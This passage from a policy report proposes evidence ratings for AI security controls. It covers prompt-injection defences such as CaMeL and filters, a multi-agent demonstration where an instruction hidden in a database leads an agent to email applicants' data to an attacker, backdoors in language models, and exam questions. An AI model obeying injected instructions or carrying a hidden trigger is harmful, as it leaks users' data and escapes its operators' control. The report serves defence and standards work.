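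CaMeL makes agents less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes task performance in the original results as comparable, but later tests found a larger loss. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of five models. The security benefit also depends on the model. The benchmark's attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so that test found lower performance with no security benefit, although stronger attacks might have succeeded.

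The protection doesn't automatically extend to groups of agents. In one demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent read the database and returned the data to a coordinating agent, which put a summary into its message to the third. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. When the researchers made agents pass outside data through a separate channel, attack success on the benchmark fell to 0.0%, but the average score on the industrial tasks fell by a further 3.2 points.

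CaMeL's principle is also hard to transfer to other kinds of work. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted it in simplified form for agents that type commands directly into a computer and found no clear security gain. This finding does not apply to CaMeL itself, but a company that builds its own simplified version could get the same result.

On the proposed rating scale, there is moderate certainty that a good filter stops at least half of published injections, and that a design that relies on limits, like CaMeL, stops at least half of injections from attackers who adapt. Outside teams tested the filter PIGuard with good results, but the evidence for filters loses a level for indirectness because those teams used one fixed attack in simulated office work. The evidence for limits loses a level because the attackers had small budgets and the tasks were also simulated.

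A requirement for limits could read:

> An agent that reads text from outside the organisation and can send data, spend money or delete records shall run under limits that prevent this text from adding actions to the user's request. Software outside the model shall enforce the limits. This requirement is strong, and the certainty of the evidence is moderate. The evidence covers single agents doing simulated office work. Groups of agents, and agents that type commands into a computer, need separate tests. Attackers may still change the details of permitted actions, such as the amount of a payment. The agent will probably complete fewer tasks under these limits.

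The requirement is strong despite the cost because it applies only to agents that can do serious damage. It also lets a company choose a cheaper limit than CaMeL, such as removing a tool. The wording for filters is weaker, although the certainty is the same:

> An agent that reads text from outside the organisation should also have a filter for known prompt injections, if tests on the organisation's own system show an acceptable loss of ordinary work. This recommendation is conditional, with moderate certainty that a good filter stops at least half of published attacks. It does not cover attackers who rewrite their text until it passes. In two studies, such attacks succeeded 28% and 71% of the time against one of the better filters. An organisation shall not give an agent more access because it has a filter.

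The last sentence is meant to prevent false confidence. It should use "shall" because weak evidence is enough to justify a strong recommendation when following it could prevent a catastrophe.

### The backdoor entry rewritten

The OWASP entry POISON ROBUST MODEL could take a similar form. The Exchange already gives some controls, such as MONITOR USE, separate fields for risk reduction and limitations, so ratings would fit its OWASP AI Exchange layout without much change. The audit's three claims need separate advice:

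A developer who suspects that an image classifier has a backdoor with a fixed visual trigger, and who can't replace the model, should prune it and then train it on clean data equal to about 10% of the original training set. This recommendation is conditional, with moderate certainty. The evidence comes mostly from small convolutional networks, and the backdoor may return if later training data contain the trigger. If a language model has a backdoor with a known trigger, a developer who can't replace the model should train it to respond normally when the trigger is present. This recommendation is also conditional, with moderate certainty. The evidence covers models with up to 8 billion parameters, and other backdoors may remain. An organisation that downloads a language model shall not treat pruning or clean training as proof that the model has no backdoor, and shall limit the model's access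 as if one were present. This requirement is strong, and there is very low certainty that the treatment removes an unknown backdoor. The organisation may still apply the treatment if it keeps a copy of the original and checks that the model still does its job.

The first two recommendations are conditional because replacing the model is often safer than repairing it. The third is a strong requirement despite its very low rating because wrongly trusting clean training could let an attacker control a company's payments. If clean training turns out to work, a company that followed the requirement will only have restricted a harmless model for a while.

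### Voluntary practices in a fast-evolving field

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It sets out ten practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. By this definition, an attack through prompt injection or a backdoor is not primarily such an incident, because somebody did instruct the agent.

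The agencies describe the practices as voluntary and the field as "fast-evolving", and they expect new technical solutions to change the details. This warning applies equally to everything in the document. The individual practices are written as commands. Developers should limit agents' network access, build ways to stop an agent quickly, and give agents instructions that state the bounds of the task. Some commands are qualified with "where possible", which is about whether a company can carry them out, not how well they work.

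"Voluntary" means that readers may decline the practices, so it doesn't show how confident the agencies are in each one. The commands to give an agent instructions and to limit its network access are worded equally strongly, and neither has an evidence rating, even though instructions work only if the agent follows them and network limits still apply when it doesn't. Most of the codes beside the technical practices refer to related security goals in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not to tests of the controls.

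The agencies had good reason not to wait for better evidence. Being able to stop an agent that is attacking outsiders fits GRADE's first situation, in which weak evidence can justify strong advice. A short label could say so:

> Organizations should build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly. This recommendation is strong because delay could cause serious harm, but the evidence for it has not yet been rated. Organizations should test the mechanism against an agent that tries to avoid it.

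Other practices would get different labels. The advice to "abide by good engineering practices" is too vague to rate. It also fails the first test for a good practice statement because it doesn't tell an engineer what to do. Limiting an agent's access to what it needs for its task is specific enough to test, and a laboratory with only a week to prepare could reasonably prioritize it over rewriting the agent's instructions.

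## Putting grades into standards, audits and exams, and keeping them current

The committee that drafted a requirement is a poor choice to label the evidence for it. Its members may have argued for the control for years, and some may work for companies that sell it. Medical guideline panels had the same problem with doctors who took money from drug makers, and they now follow rules that a security panel could copy.

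### Who should rate

In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the US Institute of Medicine asked guideline panels to include experts in research methods, clinicians from several fields, and patients. Under its standards, candidates declare their interests before appointment, only a minority of members may have conflicts of interest, and the chair may have none. A separate team usually searches for the studies and prepares the evidence tables, and the panel then judges the evidence.

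A panel for AI security could have nine members: two researchers who attack AI systems, two who build defences, two people from companies that would have to run the controls, an auditor, an expert in reviewing evidence, and someone to represent the public. Sellers could submit studies and answer questions but not vote. Attack researchers should declare interests as well, since breaking a defence helps their careers.

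Few people have expertise in a young field, so conflicts of interest will be common. In September 2026, the Dutch exam body EXIN launched a certificate with courseware by Rob van der Veer, who founded the OWASP AI Exchange, the book the exam is based on. According to EXIN's *The AI Security Certification that the market will ask for*, he also co-edits the security standard for the EU's AI Act. EXIN advertises these roles as a strength, and they do show expertise. On a rating panel, van der Veer would declare them and not vote on the Exchange's entries.

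Standards committees work by consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues from any significant interest. National standards bodies vote on the draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In the European bodies, larger countries' votes count for more. This process is good at finding requirements that companies in many countries can accept and carry out. But the vote doesn't test whether a control works, so delegates can all accept an ineffective filter.

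The two methods could be combined. An independent panel would rate the evidence for each claim about a control's effect, and the standards committee would still choose between "shall", "should" and "may". If the committee wrote "shall" for a control with a low rating, it would have to print its reason, so readers could see where it had gone beyond the evidence.

Two trained people should first rate the evidence for each claim separately, as in the study of GRADE's reliability. The panel should then publish the six-part question, the list of studies, every deduction with its reason, and any dissent. Appeals should be open to more people than at ISO, where only national member bodies can appeal. For example, a student who has broken a recommended filter should be able to appeal by sending in the code. Someone who took no part in the original rating should decide the appeal within a fixed time,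 such as 60 days, and publish the decision.

### The work involved

In *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews of medical interventions*, Borah and colleagues (2017) found that 195 registered reviews averaged about 67 weeks from registration to publication and five authors each. In *The significant cost of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Michelson and Reuter (2019) estimated that each review costs about $141,000. At that price, a separate review for each of 100 claims of effect in a standard would cost about $14 million in total, and the reviews of prompt-injection filters would be out of date before publication.

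An AI security panel can spend much less. The literature on one control is often a few dozen papers, and the panel can start with the 20 claims that matter most. If two people each work on a claim for three weeks, 20 claims take 120 person-weeks, or $480,000 at an assumed $4,000 a week. Language models could shorten the searches, with the extraction checks described earlier. The time per claim is a guess, which a pilot on three or four controls would soon test.

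Standards bodies could also share the work. They already borrow controls from one another, so one good review of input filters could serve ISO, ETSI and OWASP. EXIN says more than 165 practitioners contribute to the AI Exchange. If each gave less than a week, they could supply 120 person-weeks, though somebody else would have to rate the entries they wrote.

### What an auditor would do differently

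Today, an auditor may ask for much the same paperwork whether a control has excellent evidence behind it or almost none. Evidence ratings would let the auditor spend less time on well-supported controls and more on those with little support.

| Certainty that the control works | What the auditor asks for |
|---|---|
| High | Settings and logs showing that the control runs as it did in the studies |
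| Moderate | The same, plus a short test of whatever caused the deduction |
| Low | A full test on the actual system, with attacks adapted to the control |
| Very low | A full test if one is possible; otherwise proof that other controls limit the damage |

A program that searches a chatbot's responses for known passwords has good evidence behind it. The auditor would check that every response passes through the program and that its list of passwords is current. Companies misconfigure even simple programs, so the auditor should still test a few of them at random.

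A filter against attackers who rewrite their messages needs much more. The company and auditor first agree on a pass mark, such as at most 20% of attacks succeeding, and on how many ordinary tasks the agent must still complete. Testers then attack a copy of the system with the filter on and off. They need enough attempts, because testers who stopped after five would have missed most of the successful searches in Nasr and colleagues' AgentDojo tests. The provider in the earlier example, whose filter let through 40% of attacks, would fail the 20% limit even if its records were in good order.

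A test like this may cost a small company more than the filter itself. Suppliers could therefore test each common set-up once and share the results, so that customers need to test only what they have changed. The audit report should state the number of attempts, the date and the model version. Once a supplier replaces a model, earlier results are weak evidence about the new one.

Some weakly supported controls, such as pruning a downloaded model to remove an unknown backdoor, can't be tested locally at all. The auditor would instead check that the model can't make payments or read confidential files without approval from outside the model.

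### What the exams teach

Auditors and security staff learn many of their assumptions from professional exams. The exam for EXIN's new certificate, the AI Security Professional, closely follows the AI Exchange. EXIN's *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* (2026) says the certificate "proves" that a person can recognise how attackers target AI systems and can govern how those systems are used. It also says that OWASP does not endorse certification providers.

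Candidates for EXIN's AI security exam have 90 minutes to answer 40 multiple-choice questions without notes, and pass with 26 correct answers (65%). The preparation guide from EXIN (2026) gives 37.5% of the marks to threats, 27.5% to controls and 7.5%, or three questions, to security testing. The required reading is the AI Exchange as it stood in April 2026, though EXIN describes the same text as a "living standard" in *The AI security certification the market will ask for*. A fixed edition is fair because all candidates study the same text, but if the Exchange's volunteers corrected a claim in June, a candidate who answered according to the correction could lose a mark.

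EXIN also promises questions that require judgement instead of recall. In its sample exam (EXIN, 2026), 11 of the 40 questions describe a situation and ask for the name of the attack or control. A candidate could answer those just by memorising the Exchange's vocabulary.

A few sample questions depend on whether a control works. In question 26, users' crafted messages make a chatbot break the company's content rules. The preferred control in the answer key is an output validation layer, which "can block policy-violating responses before they reach end users". The question mainly tests whether the candidate knows which controls belong to the company and which to the model's supplier, but the answer doesn't mention that attackers may get past the layer. The key to question 31 does include this limitation, as one reason for rejecting a plan that relies on automated output filters.

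Question 30 concerns a hospital's email agent that obeys injected instructions. The answer key marks narrow permissions and human approval for risky actions as correct, and user training and a more advanced model as wrong. This fits the research on limits fairly well, but the key goes too far in stating that these measures prevent unauthorised responses "even when the model is fooled", since a hurried employee may approve a bad email.

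Question 31 rewards knowledge of the Exchange's list more than knowledge of which measures work. One answer, "strong input validation, constrained tool permissions, and periodic human-in-the-loop reviews", is marked wrong because it omits continuous validation and tests for unwanted bias, which are on the list. A candidate could make a good case for that answer. Bias tests are valuable, but they don't stop an agent from obeying an attacker.

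Question 35 is the best of these. A chatbot has blocked several injections, and the candidate has to choose the next step. The correct answer is to try injections with different wording, encoding and format. Declaring the defences adequate and repeating the same test are both wrong answers. These variations are less than a full adaptive attack, but the candidate has to understand why a passed test may prove little.

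None of the sample questions is about whether pruning or fine-tuning removes a backdoor. EXIN's published objectives require candidates to identify and explain poisoning but do not cover its removal. The exam may therefore do little to spread the Exchange's weakest claims about backdoors, though candidates will still read them in the required text.

CompTIA and ISACA, two larger certification bodies, offer competing exams:

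| | EXIN AI Security Professional | CompTIA SecAI+ | ISACA AAISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 40 | Up to 60, some practical | 90 |
| Entry requirement | None | None; experience recommended | CISM or CISSP certificate |
| Largest topic | Threats (37.5%) | Securing AI systems (40%) | Technologies and controls (38%) |
| Closest objective to judging a control | Describing test strategies | Testing and validating guardrails | Reviewing controls and monitoring metrics |

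Under CompTIA's objectives (2025), candidates must "analyze the evidence of an attack" and suggest controls in response. Here, "evidence" means signs that an attack took place, such as suspicious prompts in a log. The list of suggested controls includes prompt firewalls, prompt templates and least privilege, with no indication that some have far better support than others. The 22 tasks in ISACA's outline include designing tests, regularly reviewing controls and defining security metrics. How well managers do these tasks depends on whether they can tell a weak test from a strong one, but no task mentions reading research.

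Practical questions give SecAI+ an advantage, because an examiner could ask the candidate to attack a filter. But the exam, which launched on 17 February 2026, will not retire for about three years after launch, according to CompTIA's *SecAI+*. CompTIA does update individual questions in the meantime.

Any of the three bodies could add a question like this one:

> A company's AI agent reads suppliers' emails and can pay invoices. The seller of a filter reports that it blocked all 1,000 prompt injections in a public collection. What should the company conclude?
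>
> A) The filter will stop at least 99% of the injections that the agent receives.
>
> B) The filter recognises published injections, but attackers may get past it by rewording theirs.
>
> C) The result has no value because the seller ran the test.
>
> D) The filter will be safe to rely on once it passes a test with 10,000 similar injections.

The answer is B. Option A would be reasonable only if attackers picked their messages at random from the same collection. Option C goes too far, because a seller's test warrants less certainty but still counts as evidence. A candidate who chooses D sees that more data narrows the uncertainty but misses that all of it concerns the wrong attacker.

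Exam bodies should also record which questions depend on a control working, and the rating each question is based on. When a panel changes that rating, the exam body can withdraw the question that week without changing the rest of the exam.

### When a rating expires

Medical guidelines also go out of date. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) checked 17 American guidelines against newer research. They estimated that one in ten was no longer valid after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and recommended a check every three years. ISO requires a review of each standard at least every five years. Even three years is far too long for prompt-injection filters, because new attacks appear monthly.

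Some medical panels now produce *living guidelines*, in which they update one recommendation as soon as important evidence appears, without revising the rest. Reviewers repeat the literature search at short intervals, often monthly, and add new studies to the evidence table. The panel meets only if those studies could change the advice. The World Health Organization ran its guideline on covid-19 drugs this way from 2020, which allowed it to recommend against the antibody drugs once omicron had spread.

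Constantly searching for new studies is expensive, so methodologists reserve it for questions where the decision matters, the present evidence is uncertain and more studies are likely. Many AI controls meet all three conditions. A panel with little money could maintain living ratings for controls that a standard requires with "shall" and check the others once a year.

The standard should state in advance what reopens a rating. The time limits below are suggestions.

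| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A reproducible attack refutes a claim that a control "prevents" something | Withdraw the claim within a week |
| An adaptive attack greatly weakens a control with an average claim | Mark the rating "under review" within a week; rate again within 60 days |
| Companies start using the control on a new kind of system | Check indirectness within 90 days |
| An independent team publishes a good result | Consider a higher rating at the next monthly search |
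| Nothing happens for 12 months | Repeat the search, or mark the rating "expired" |

A control should stay required after its rating expires. Companies shouldn't switch off their filters just because the panel ran out of money to renew the rating. Auditors would instead treat the control as weakly supported and ask for a local test.

Withdrawing a requirement needs more care than lowering its rating. A filter that stops only a tenth of attacks may still be worth keeping where it is already installed, but the standard should not require new adopters to buy it. If a control does harm, as forced password changes may have done, the standard should set an end date for it and prohibit it with a "shall not". The standards body should also notify the contract bodies, certifiers and exam providers that copied the requirement, because practitioners are slow to abandon advice that has been reversed.

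### How cryptography retires a standard

Cryptographers have more practice at withdrawing recommendations than anyone else in security. NIST classifies algorithms as acceptable, deprecated (allowed, but with a known risk), legacy use only (such as reading old files), or disallowed. An algorithm can move through these stages over many years, and buyers know the dates in advance.

SHA-1, a method for producing a short fingerprint of a file, shows how long that can take. In 2005, researchers described a way to find two files with the same fingerprint faster than SHA-1's designers had intended. NIST disallowed SHA-1 for creating digital signatures after 2013, and in 2017 a team from Google and a Dutch research institute produced the first public pair of such files. NIST has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for removing SHA-1 completely. The important rule, on signatures, therefore changed before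 the attack was practical, but full removal will have taken 25 years from the 2005 finding.

This is easier than retiring an AI control, partly because researchers can express an attack on a cipher as the number of steps it needs, which gives a common measure of the remaining margin. Some breaks are also easy to check. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected a system in use, and Anthropic published both. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers keys from a weakened version. A small speed-up like the one against AES is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof,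 but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. The advisory, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some systems in use. The same day, eight large technology companies backed the faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

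Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies are withholding their methods. They have also brought forward their own switch to the post-quantum standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

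In GRADE's terms, the authorities made a strong recommendation without publishing the evidence table. Most readers can't judge the finding, but they have more than the companies' word for it. British officials confirmed that the discovery exists, and the companies are themselves paying to move early. Under GRADE, the recommendation could also be justified even if the evidence were weak, because the possible harm is very large and a replacement is ready.

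AI security usually lacks that replacement. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, so organisations that give up an older algorithm have new ones to adopt. A standards body that withdraws an injection filter can recommend limits on the agent, though the agent will then complete fewer tasks, but it can't name a new filter that solves the problem. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms quickly as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. The same applies to AI controls, since a lowered rating is less of a problem for a company that can replace its filter in a day than for one that has built the filter into forty products.

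### NIST's June 2026 proof

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist there and an author of its catalogue of attacks. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt, so companies should abandon the "one and done" model of security. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* had already set out the argument in a draft (Vassilev, 2025), and the journal version is Vassilev (2026).

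The 2025 text adapts a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but a million random letters need a program about as long as the text. The proof has four steps:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen a hostile prompt with harmless words.
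2. Only finitely many programs have a length of *n* bits or less. Infinitely many of the blocked prompts therefore have no program that short.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about one of those prompts. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found that prompt, and print it.
4. The search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code. For a large *n*, it is shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a text that no such short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never find the proof.

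The first version of the theorem assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. The second covers real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text, and assumes these systems have access to every program that prints a text within that limit. Both versions treat guardrails as fixed rules that a computer carries out, whatever the model's design.

The proof establishes less than the announcement suggests. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without computing that length. Every prompt in the argument is one that the policy already blocks. A chatbot that refuses all messages has a fixed guardrail that no prompt can get past, although such a chatbot is useless. The 2025 text doesn't show how Vassilev gets from unprovable statements to successful attacks, so it doesn't establish that some hostile prompt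 will always get through a useful guardrail.

The conclusion may well be right for other reasons. Vassilev points out that people can hide the same request in a poem, a role-play or a drawing made of text characters, or approach it gradually over a long conversation. No organisation could test every prompt that fits into a modern model. Adaptive attacks have also succeeded against many defences, and this experimental record supports NIST's advice better than the theorem does.

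NIST favours continuous updating because the proof doesn't give attackers a way to find the prompts it describes, so defenders have time to look for them first. Each time defenders add a rule against a newly discovered prompt, attackers have to find another. Vassilev recommends permanent red teams, regular updates and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have.

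The claim that updates make attacks harder is itself a claim of effect. The 2025 text states only that they "may be effective", and the theorem applies to the updated rules as much as to the old ones. A company can test the claim by recording how many attempts its red team needs per success before and after each update, using attacks that the update's developers haven't seen. If the number stays at 30 for a year, the updates aren't making attacks harder.

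The proof changes little for ratings, because a standards body should already distrust a claim that guardrails stop every prompt. A claim that a filter stops half of published injections can be true even if some prompt always gets through. The proof also doesn't weaken the case for limits such as withholding a tool.

### Do low ratings help attackers?

A public table of weak controls could help attackers choose what to attack. An attacker who knows that a standard requires a certain filter, and that a panel gives it a low rating against rewritten messages, can skip the controls that work and attack the filter first. Companies bound by contract to use the filter may be unable to replace it quickly.

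Attackers would usually learn little from the ratings, because panels rate studies that are already public. Nasr and colleagues, for example, have published attack success rates against named filters. An attacker can also test a filter privately for a few dollars. A low rating may mean only that nobody has run a good test, which gives an attacker no method. Buyers are in a worse position, because they have no attack team and only the seller's brochure to read.

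The objection is much stronger when a rating depends on an unpublished attack that still works. When Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide in December how much to disclose about such attacks, they told the government first, then announced what organisations should do without revealing how the attacks work. In the same statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A rating panel could likewise lower the rating at once, tell companies what to change, and withhold the attack method for a fixed period, such as 90 days.

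Secrecy also protects sellers and committees from embarrassment, so they shouldn't decide alone what to withhold. Someone without a stake in the control should approve each decision to withhold evidence, and the public table should show that the panel has seen evidence it can't yet publish. Test results for a particular company need different treatment. If a test finds that a named bank's chatbot fails 40% of the time, only the bank, its auditor and, under contract, its major customers should see that result until the bank has fixed the problem.
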